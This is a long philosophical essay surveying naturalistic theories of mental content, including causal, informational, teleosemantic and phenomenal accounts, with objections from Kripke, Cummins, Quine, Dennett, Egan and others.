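Ana thinks that the oak will lose its leaves tomorrow. Tomorrow can't have caused her thought, unless causes can come after their effects. Listing the past causes of her thoughts about tomorrow wouldn't help either, because "tomorrow" refers to a different day depending on when she thinks it. The natural reply is again that the concept combines simpler ones, as in "the day after this one". Ana can learn what "after" means from events that have already happened.

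Dretske's theory has an advantage here because a state can carry information about something without being caused by it. A falling barometer indicates that rain is more likely tomorrow because the same weather system causes both. This helps explain how an expectation can be reliable. But Ana can also wonder about the first Monday of 2090, even if nothing in her head is correlated with what happens then.

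Todd Buras argued in 2009 that some thoughts are about themselves, as "This thought is false" seems to be. Nothing causes itself, he argued, so these thoughts aren't about their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a causal theorist can accept this, because the whole thought can get its content from its parts, and a causal theory may be true of some of those parts.

### Numbers and "not"

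Suitable parts are harder to find for arithmetic and logic. Groups of three trees might cause Ana's state for "three", but nothing similar is plausible for 4,817, and addition is an abstract function that doesn't cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that causal theorists typically concede this and treat their conditions as sufficient for content but not necessary. This concession is more reasonable here than for unicorns, because there is a principled difference between abstract and physical things. It suggests that mathematical and logical concepts may get their content from their inferential role, meaning how they are used in reasoning with other concepts.

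Two rules are enough for addition:

n + 0 = n;

n + next(m) = next(n + m).

Here next(m) is the number that follows m in counting. To work out 3 + 2, Ana applies the second rule twice and then the first, which gives next(next(3)), or 5. If a state leads her to reason like this, it is natural to say that the state means addition.

Kripke showed in 1982 that even this is less secure than it looks. Suppose that Ana has never added a number as large as 57. Let "quus" name a function that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. All her past sums fit both functions. Her dispositions don't settle which one she means either. She would answer 125, not 5, if someone asked her for 68 + 57, but she would also make mistakes in long sums and die before finishing the longest ones, so her dispositions don't exactly match addition. If we ignore her mistakes,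 we need to explain what makes them mistakes without assuming that she means addition. This is the disjunction problem again, and here we can't appeal to causes to solve it.

Negation raises a different difficulty. Let N be the state that turns the thought that there is a tree ahead into the thought that there isn't. The inferences N allows, such as from N(N(p)) to p, are not enough to define it. In 1943 Rudolf Carnap pointed out that the usual rules of inference are compatible with an interpretation on which every sentence is true, including p and its negation, since no inference can lead from truth to falsehood if nothing is false. We can rule out that interpretation only if N's role involves rejecting thoughts as well as accepting them, so that Ana accepts N(p) when she rejects p.

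Even then, we need a reason to connect accepting a thought with its being true, which a theory like Papineau's could supply. If Ana wants shelter and believes there is no tree ahead, she will look elsewhere, and this generally helps her get what she wants if there really is no tree. N's role in her reasoning and the success of her actions could then together fix what N means.

Inferences may help to fix the meaning of "tree", as they may for "not", but they can't all do so. Ana and her neighbour draw many different inferences about trees, and if all of these mattered, the two would never share a thought about one. Rupert thinks we overrate inferences because we rely on them so heavily when we learn. Suppose a parent points at a zebra and says "Look at the fep zebra." A child is unlikely to decide that "fep" means "striped", since all zebras are striped and the remark would be pointless. If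 the parent says "Look at that fep animal" instead, the child may well decide that it means "striped". The inference helps the child find the right property, but on Rupert's view it isn't part of what "fep" means. This is a good explanation for stripes and trees, which are in the world for the child to find, but it doesn't carry over to "not", which has no corresponding thing for inferences to lead us to.

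### Derived functions

Teleosemantics has a similar gap, because our ancestors had no states for lamp-posts or tablet computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible that natural selection directly fixes the functions of sensory states, but that most concepts get their functions in other ways. One is learning by reward, which requires a state to have been useful already. Millikan's derived functions don't require past usefulness.

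A new state can get its function from the mechanism that produces it, as a honeybee's dance about a new patch of flowers does. Millikan's best-known example is the chameleon, whose skin can match a surface that no chameleon has ever encountered. The new pattern's function is to hide the animal there.

Learning could work in the same way. Suppose selection favoured a mechanism in our ancestors because it formed states that helped them track whatever kinds they came across. When Ana first sees a baobab, the mechanism forms a new state, whose function is to help her track baobabs. The state can be about baobabs before it has helped her. If it later occurs in response to a concrete water tower, it is false.

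The answer depends on how we describe the mechanism's function. We can't say that it is for forming *thoughts about* kinds, because that assumes what we want to explain. "Helping her keep track of a kind" is better, but a baobab is also a tree and a plant, so the *qua* problem returns. Millikan's best answer is probably that we can learn different things about different kinds. Baobabs share many properties that other trees lack, and a mechanism that lumped them together with birches would have missed these properties.

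### Does recognising a dog require a theory of dogs?

So far we have assumed that some concepts get their content from direct contact with things. Cummins (1997) argues in *The LOT of the Causal Theory of Mental Content* that this is harder than causal theorists suppose. "LOT" is the "language of thought", the system of inner symbols that Fodor and Rupert believe we think in.

The argument starts from the fact that no sense organ responds to dogs as such. To recognise a dog, a child has to know something about dogs, for instance that they have fur, tails and four legs. If we think in a language of thought, this knowledge consists of symbols that already have content. So a child can't acquire a symbol for dogs without already having other symbols, and the same seems to be true of the symbols for fur and tails. If every symbol for something in the outside world depends on such knowledge, it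 is hard to see how anyone could acquire the first one.

Cummins argues in the second part that giving up the language of thought wouldn't help, because a causal theory requires one. On a causal theory, each basic symbol needs a mechanism to detect what it stands for, and a brain can hold only finitely many mechanisms. But there is no limit to how many thoughts we could have, so we must form them by combining a limited stock of symbols.

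Fodor had already answered a version of the point about detection in 1987. Physicists need a lot of theory to detect a proton, but Fodor held that the content of the physicist's symbol depends only on its reliable link to protons, however that link comes about. On this view, a theory of dogs could help connect a symbol with dogs without being part of what the symbol means. But Fodor's answer doesn't explain where the theory's own symbols got their content.

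Rupert replied at length to Cummins in 2001, and the 2008 paper sets out the main idea. A child can use concepts she already has to direct her attention to dogs, until some group of nerve cells comes to respond to them reliably. That group is then a new basic symbol, not an abbreviation for "furry thing with a tail". For the earliest concepts, Rupert appeals to the physical development of the brain, which requires no inference. The brain's structure makes it likely that some part of it will become sensitive to certain properties, and encounters with those properties make the connection stable.

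This reply seems to work for the concept of a dog, because a child has usually learned other things before acquiring it. It works for the earliest concepts only if a brain can detect something beyond its sensory input without a theory. Toads allow for the distance of their prey, and we can probably describe how they do so without attributing knowledge to them. If infants pick out solid objects in a similar way, concept learning can start. If that processing already relies on states with content, Cummins's objection stands.

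A theory that works for perception therefore covers much of thought, but probably not all of it. When Ana thinks that there won't be an elm here tomorrow, perception may determine what "here" is about, but she relies on botanists for "elm", on a combination of simpler concepts for "tomorrow", and on inference for "not". Naturalists can accept this mixture, since none of these need involve anything mysterious. But they still have to explain how the parts combine into a single thought that can be true or false, and a theory of what causes each part doesn't explain that.

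## Do these theories explain aboutness or change the subject?

Suppose a naturalistic theory always gave the right answer, so that it implied T is about trees and not about lamp-posts, retinal patterns or tall dark shapes. Some critics would still say that it failed to explain aboutness, because they think aboutness comes from conscious experience. Others would say that there was no right answer to give, because there is no deep fact about what T is about.

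### Two minds with the same experience

Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject the separation of consciousness and aboutness into two problems, which many philosophers accept while expecting aboutness to be the easier one. When we bite into an apple, its look, weight, crunch and taste all seem to belong to one object, so the experience already presents us with a thing in a world. Horgan and Tienson hold that it does so because of what it is like to have the experience, and they call this kind of aboutness phenomenal intentionality.

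Horgan and Tienson's argument uses "phenomenal duplicates", creatures whose experiences are exactly alike throughout their existence. Ana's duplicate might be a brain in a vat. It seems to the brain, as it does to Ana, that there is an oak ahead. The brain is wrong, and it can be wrong only if its experience has a content that doesn't fit the facts. Their own example is a picture that looks crooked. A person and a duplicate might each seem to check the picture with a level and discover that an uneven wall had misled them. They would be checking for the same thing, which is good evidence that their experiences have the same content.

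We can set out the argument like this:

1. What it is like to be in a state is enough to give the state a certain kind of content, and much of our mental life has content of this kind.
2. What it is like to be in a state depends only on what is going on in the brain. Things outside matter only because they cause what goes on there.
3. So much of our mental life has content that depends only on what is going on in the brain.
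4. Causal, informational and teleological theories make all content depend on relations to things outside.
5. So these theories can't be true of all content.

Horgan and Tienson support the second premise by pointing out that an oak affects Ana's experience only through her eyes, and her eyes affect it only through the impulses they send along her nerves. They think her experience would be the same if something else produced the same impulses.

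They don't claim that experience settles everything. Suppose Alfred and Bertrand look at different barns and each says "That's an old barn." Whether each is right depends on the age of a different barn, but both statements require that the speaker is facing a real barn, not a piece of stage scenery, and that it is old. Experience fixes this shared requirement, and the speaker's relations to things outside him fix which barn he refers to. Naturalists therefore still have to explain, for instance, which relation ties Ana's memory to the oak by the gate and not to its twin.

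The first premise is more convincing for seeing than for thinking, but Horgan and Tienson apply it to both. They note that "Visiting relatives can be boring" feels different depending on whether we take it to be about relatives who visit or about going to visit them. Someone working in a garage may also reach for a tool in a cabinet, aware of where it is, without putting this into words. These examples suggest that thinking has a feel of its own, but not that the feel is specific enough to determine what we are thinking. Apart from the words, thinking about elms may feel to Ana exactly like thinking about beeches. Horgan and Tienson could reply that these thoughts differ in reference, which they already accept can depend on things outside the thinker.

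In *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, Bailey and Richards (2013) object that Horgan and Tienson haven't shown that experience and content vary together in the particular way their argument requires. Bailey and Richards see too little reason to think that experience determines even the beliefs we form by perceiving. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) also objects that Horgan and Tienson don't make clear what kind of content experience is supposed to determine.

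### Does experience depend on what it tracks?

Dretske and Michael Tye reverse this order of explanation. They take experience to be a kind of representation, and think that what an experience is like depends on what it represents. They explain what it represents naturalistically, Dretske by what the state has the function of indicating and Tye by what would cause it in optimal conditions. Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, describes the general position as the view that colours, sounds and smells are physical properties of things outside us, and that we can be conscious of them only if our senses are suitably connected to them. If so, the second premise is false. A brain that had never had the right connections would lack Ana's experiences even if its cells fired exactly as hers do.

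The point about nerve impulses doesn't refute this, because it shows only that an oak affects Ana's experience by changing something inside her, not that the inner state would be the same experience whatever its background. Two scars can be exactly alike even though only one is a vaccination scar. Horgan and Tienson answer that careful introspection makes it self-evident that experience doesn't depend on anything beyond itself. But introspection seems a better way for Ana to learn what her experience is like than what it depends on.

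Still, Dretske and Tye face consequences that are hard to accept. Dretske, as we have seen, must deny that Swampman has experiences. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Naturalizing intentionality*, describe a case that also troubles theories without a historical element. A copy of someone's brain appears by chance in a life-sustaining box in space, where it can have no contact with anything outside. Tracking covers detecting things, carrying information about them and otherwise corresponding to them, and the brain plausibly does none of these. So on any tracking theory the brain represents nothing, and if experience depends on tracking, it experiences nothing either. A naturalist could instead reject the first premise and treat the brain as Neander and Papineau treat Swampman, as possibly conscious without being in any state that is about anything, but this is no easier to accept for the brain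 than for Swampman.

### Could colour experience always be wrong?

The colours of ordinary leaves raise a similar problem. On a tracking theory, Ana's experience of green presumably represents the way a leaf reflects light of different wavelengths. Mendelovici and Bourget earlier objected to Neander that the similarities among colours don't match the similarities among ways of reflecting light. Taste raises the same problem, since some chemicals closely related to the sweetener aspartame taste very different from it, while a wide variety of chemicals taste bitter.

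Mendelovici and Bourget also object that reflecting light is the wrong sort of property for colour experiences to represent. The leaf seems to Ana to have a simple quality spread over its surface. She can't infer anything about wavelengths from seeing it, and nothing she does suggests that she takes the leaf to have such a complicated property. They conclude that colour experiences represent simple qualities, which things in the world arguably don't have. If they don't, everyone who sees a green leaf is mistaken about it.

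Angela Mendelovici uses the term "reliable misrepresentation" for cases in which a mental state gets things wrong in the same way every time. Such a state can be as useful as a true one. If ripe apples always look red to Ana and unripe ones always look green, she can pick the ripe ones even if no apple is actually red or green.

In 2013 Mendelovici used the possibility of reliable misrepresentation against tracking theories. Suppose a state occurs with the same property every time, including in the conditions supposed to fix its content. On a tracking theory, the state is then about that property, so it is always true. The theory therefore rules out reliable misrepresentation, and with it the view that nothing is really coloured, before anyone has looked at the evidence about colour.

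Artiga replied that teleosemantics allows for most cases of reliable misrepresentation, that the cases it excludes are no great loss, and that it doesn't commit anyone to a problematic view about whether colours are real. The theory can certainly allow for some cases. If the squirrel's descendants lived where every dark upright shape was a smooth steel lamp-post, their state Q would always be false, because Q gets its content from the forest where it evolved. But this explanation doesn't apply to colour experience, because leaves presumably lacked simple greenness throughout our evolution too.

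A better reply for colour is that a complicated property can look simple, as water did before anyone knew that it was H₂O. Mendelovici and Bourget consider a related proposal, on which we represent the tracked property under a certain "mode of presentation". They object that the mode of presentation would then explain everything about what we are aware of, and the tracked property would explain none of it. This objection is serious for colours but much weaker for T. When Ana thinks about a tree, she can tell by introspection that her thought is about a tree, and a good tracking theory is supposed to give the same result.

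### The hard problem of aboutness

The dispute over colour is partly about method. Neander's argument from the science of vision assumes that a perceptual state can represent only what it is normally causally sensitive to. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that anyone who rejects causal theories will also reject this principle, so it can't be a neutral test. They prefer to rely on introspection and on the effects a state has on our other thoughts and behaviour. Introspection can tell us, for example, that we are thinking about a white sandy beach and not the inside of a volcano. They suspect that Neander's theory may be right about what cognitive scientists call representation but wrong about the aboutness we notice in ourselves.

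Mendelovici and Bourget distinguish a hard problem of aboutness from several easier ones. The hard problem is to explain the everyday phenomenon of a thought being about something, as when Ana remembers the oak. The easier problems concern the beliefs and desires we use to explain one another's behaviour, the representations that scientists find in brains, and the logical oddities of sentences about beliefs. In their view, naturalistic theories either address only the easier problems or assume, without good reason, that solving them would solve the hard one.

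The name recalls the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem of consciousness", which is to explain why a given mental state feels the way it does, or feels like anything at all. Horgan and Tienson think that problem already includes aboutness. If experiences are about things by nature, then explaining an experience includes explaining why a state with a given physical basis is about one particular thing.

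We can fairly ask naturalists why the scientists' notion and the everyday one should pick out the same thing. But Mendelovici and Bourget's own tests include a state's effects on behaviour, and naturalists can explain why T leads Ana to shelter, and why she fails to find it when T leads her to a lamp-post. We also can't use introspection to find out what a frog's states are about, or what Ana's brain states are about when she isn't conscious of them. Naturalistic theories seem least able to explain why it feels like anything for Ana to have a tree in mind, and the two sides disagree about whether that feeling is part of aboutness or only accompanies it.

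### How does an experience represent a square?

Appealing to experience may leave just as much unexplained. Ott is pessimistic about naturalistic theories, but he also points out that defenders of phenomenal intentionality haven't said how an experience represents anything in the world. Suppose they say that an experience represents a square because it has a "squarish" character. If this only means that the experience is accurate when there is a square in front of us, it restates what we wanted to explain. If it means that the experience is itself square in some way, it explains representation by resemblance.

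These theories can't explain aboutness by truth alone. Suppose we say that the thought that a boulder is mossy represents a mossy boulder if there is one. If the boulder is bare, the thought should be false but still about that boulder. Yet if truth is the only link between thoughts and things, a false thought isn't linked to anything. So we also have to explain how one part of the thought refers to the boulder. The same part can occur in other thoughts, such as the thought that the boulder is probably damp.

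This explanation has to appeal to a relation that holds just because of what the experience and the object are like in themselves. If it appealed to causes or evolution, experience alone wouldn't fix the content. Ott thinks resemblance is the only candidate, and counts matching structure as a version of it. Readers who reject resemblance can treat the argument as a refutation of phenomenal intentionality.

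Besides the classical arguments against likeness, Ott considers the objection that the shapes and sizes in our experience rarely match those of real things. As a hawk flies towards Jane, it takes up more and more of her visual field, but she doesn't usually see it as growing. Ott replies that experience has two layers, one in which the hawk expands and one in which it stays the same size, and that Jane normally attends to the second. This seems true to experience, but it doesn't explain why the steady size is a size *of the hawk*. On Ott's account, the only explanation is that the steady size is like the hawk's real size.

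Defenders could instead treat the link between an experience and its object as basic. But this would say where aboutness comes from without explaining it, so they could hardly criticise naturalists for leaving it unexplained.

### Quine's rabbits and Dennett's drinks machine

W. V. O. Quine doubted that there is a determinate fact about what a word refers to. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch, whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. Neander (2015) explains in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist* that the word might refer to rabbits, to brief time slices of rabbits, or to attached rabbit parts. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist could point twice and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", but the words taken to mean "the same as" might mean "part of the same rabbit as". Quine thought that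 with enough adjustments like this, incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers do.

The same doubt applies to T. Lamp-posts sometimes appear without trees, but attached tree parts never do, so we cannot use any record of what causes T to distinguish trees from their attached parts. A naturalist can appeal to what T does for Ana. If concepts are for reidentifying things, as Millikan holds, a time slice of a tree is a poor candidate for what T is about, since it is gone before Ana could meet it again. Quine could redescribe reidentification as using what she learned from one slice when she meets another slice of the same tree. But that description has to mention the tree, which gives us some reason to prefer the simpler description, that she reidentifies the tree.

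Horgan and Tienson answer Quine by appealing to experience. They say thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets". They argue that we experience the words in our heads as meaning something, so the difference is not only in the words. This may explain why nobody is in doubt about their own thoughts, but it doesn't help us settle what a frog's state is about or what an unfamiliar speaker means.

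Daniel Dennett gave up the search for a deeper fact that makes a thought about something, but he still held that people have beliefs. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. We can work through the physics of its circuits, rely on how its program is designed to work, or take the intentional stance, which means assuming that it wants to win and will choose a good move. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance.

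Dennett applies this to aboutness with the example of a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and it releases a drink. If a worthless metal disc produces that state, the machine has made a mistake. Then someone moves the machine to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, produces the same state. At first this also seems to be a mistake, but if the new owners chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, the state soon comes to be about those. Dennett sees no precise moment at which the meaning changes, and no hidden fact that would settle the unclear cases. He thinks we are in the same position, with natural selection in place of the owners.

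This doesn't make beliefs a fiction. Someone who followed every particle in Ana's body might predict that she will end up under the oak, but would miss that she would have taken another path if the gate had been locked. Dennett regards such patterns as real, whether or not anyone uses them to make predictions. Many naturalists can agree and still want to know what in Ana's brain produces the pattern, which is partly what the theories of T are meant to explain.

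### Is content only a gloss?

Frances Egan defends a newer form of this doubt in the 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, and summarises it in three claims in a Brains Blog precis of the book. First, calling a state a representation doesn't assume any special relation between the state and what it is about. Second, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Third, we attribute content for practical purposes, to describe features of the mind that aren't themselves about anything.

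We can describe how an adding device works by mapping its physical states to numbers, so that the states we map to 2 and 3 lead to the one we map to 5. The mapping captures how the device's states cause one another, and Egan sees little point in asking whether they really represent numbers. Vision scientists similarly describe an early stage of vision as taking in light intensities and computing how fast they change across the image. They may add that its output represents an edge. Egan calls this addition a gloss on the theory. The computation and facts about the environment, such as what usually accompanies the output, already explain why the system succeeds. The gloss lets scientists classify some results as mistakes and connects the computation with the ability they wanted to explain, seeing edges.

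On this view, we don't have to choose a single content for the frog's state F. A scientist can interpret F as meaning "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the prey-catching mechanism works. According to Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan treats ordinary beliefs similarly, comparing them with temperatures. An object at 20°C has a property that we locate on a numerical scale, but the object contains no number. Likewise, when we say that Ana believes there is an oak ahead, we use a sentence to pick out a state of hers.

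Neander's main objection to such views is that a scientist's aims are themselves about things. If the content of F depends on what biologists want to explain, we need to know what gives those wants their content. This is like the regress of interpreters that led philosophers to look for underived content. One could limit the view to brain states, but then a separate account would have to explain how people's thoughts are about things. Egan can't easily limit the view this way, since it is supposed to cover ordinary beliefs as well.

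Neander also asks whether talk of content will still be useful in the long run. If it won't, we should eventually drop it, as eliminativists recommend. If it will, its usefulness is hard to explain unless there is something real behind it. Researchers with different aims also needn't attribute competing contents to the same state. An ecologist can call a worm the toad's prey without assuming that the toad represents it as prey. The toad's T5(2) cells also help to locate the worm and to start the toad turning towards it, but these roles add to the cells' content without conflicting with the rest of it, so one state can be right about what something is and wrong about where it is.

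A reader of Egan's summary objected that scientists rely on content from the start, because they set out to explain something they already describe as catching prey. Egan replied that scientists do describe what they want to explain in terms of aboutness, but that their explanation needn't use those terms. This is a good answer to the reader, but not to Neander's question about the scientists' own aims.

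Egan treats the vehicles of representation as real and their contents as a gloss. Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists use content to decide what the vehicles are. Researchers look for signals that correlate with a stimulus or an action, and as they do so they may change their minds about whether the vehicle is a cell's firing rate, the timing of its firing or the activity of a whole population. Mace and Roskies admit that a finished theory might not need content. That seems to give Egan a reply, because what scientists need to discover a mechanism needn't be part of how it works.

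Orlandi adds that being unsure exactly what a toad's cells represent doesn't show that they represent nothing. Orlandi also asks why "believes that it is raining" so reliably picks out the state that makes people behave as if it is raining. The obvious answer is that the state represents rain. Egan can say that the phrase picks out the state by what usually causes it and what it makes people do. But a naturalist might reply that this is the beginning of a theory of content.

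### Do simple minds have truth conditions?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree that evolution can give an inner state the job of guiding behaviour towards something, but they deny that this makes the state true or false. A correlation isn't a truth condition, and they don't think adding a function makes it one. They call the problem of explaining where truth conditions come from the Hard Problem of Content. Unlike Mendelovici and Bourget's hard problem, it doesn't depend on what experience is like. Hutto and Myin conclude that simple minds can be directed at things without representing them, and that content arises only with social practices.

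Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection may apply to theories like Dretske's and Neander's, which add functions to correlations, but not to Millikan's. Millikan's mapping rules come from how a signal's producer and consumer evolved together, not from correlations, so they apply to each individual signal, even an accidental one. If a frog's visual cells misfire just as a fly passes, the signal is true by luck. On this view, a heart can fail without being false because it isn't a signal between a producer and a consumer.

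The philosopher John Haugeland tried to describe a kind of error that biology can't account for. Suppose some butterflies are poisonous, most of them yellow, and a species of bird has evolved to avoid yellow butterflies. Because of a quirk in how they detect yellow, the birds also avoid a generally edible butterfly with red and green stripes. Haugeland held that we can't say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because this is how normal birds respond. He thought such mistakes require a commitment to how objects must behave. Mann and Pain answer that this commitment might depend on functions, including those from learning or culture. Millikan could also say that the birds' state means "poisonous", since avoiding butterflies helped only when they were poisonous, and that the whole species is therefore wrong about the striped ones.

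Hutto and Myin also require that a state represent its object in a particular way, as when Ana thinks of the oak as an oak and not as the oldest living thing in the county. Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to account for this. They imagine Fred, who doesn't know that Mark Twain is his neighbour Sam Clemens. He hardly cares when he reads that Twain has died, but is upset when the grocer tells him that Clemens has died. On Millikan's view, Fred's two beliefs have the same content but different vehicles, which are connected with different names and memories. This explains why he is upset only the second time. Some philosophers will insist that Fred has learned something new from the grocer, and that a theory of content should count it as new. But that dispute is about people like Fred, and doesn't show that a frog's signal can't be false.

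### Would failure matter?

Jerry Fodor thought that if our ordinary psychology of beliefs and desires collapsed, it would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". He suspected that people doubt that beliefs are real mainly because nobody can see how to naturalise them. Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, argue that nothing terrible would follow if we couldn't naturalise them. For each meaning of "naturalise" they consider, they argue that either failure would be harmless or we have no good reason to expect it.

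If naturalising aboutness means defining it in other terms, we will probably fail, but we can't define "pig" that way either, and pigs are real. If it means finding a hidden nature, as chemists did for water, then couches, wars and famines are real things that have none. Perhaps it means showing that what a person thinks depends only on the person's present physical state. Whether something is an original Picasso doesn't depend only on its present physical state, because a copy with every atom in the same place would still be a copy. Yet original Picassos exist and can have physical effects, such as when a sculpture falls on someone.

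Stich and Laurence think that Fodor's more modest aim, to give only a sufficient condition for content, is too easy to achieve. For example, if a sound is Fodor's most recent utterance of the sentence "Meaning holism is a crazy doctrine", then it is about meaning holism. This condition is sufficient but explains nothing, so Fodor must have wanted more than a sufficient condition.

On the weakest reading they consider, two things in the same world can't differ in content unless they also differ in some other way. This can hardly be false, because two things alike in every other respect, including their location and history, would be one thing.

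If Stich and Laurence are right, we can reject Quine's choice between giving up physicalism and treating talk of beliefs as baseless. We can accept that Ana believes there is an oak by the gate without first having a theory of content. They still think a successful theory could be valuable, and physicalists have a further reason to want one, since they hold that nothing could match our world in every physical respect, including its past, and yet differ in what anyone thinks. Stich and Laurence consider a similar claim about all the facts that don't involve aboutness, and see no reason to worry about it until someone gives a plausible argument against it. Someone who believes that aboutness comes from experience, and that experience isn't physical, will think there already is one.
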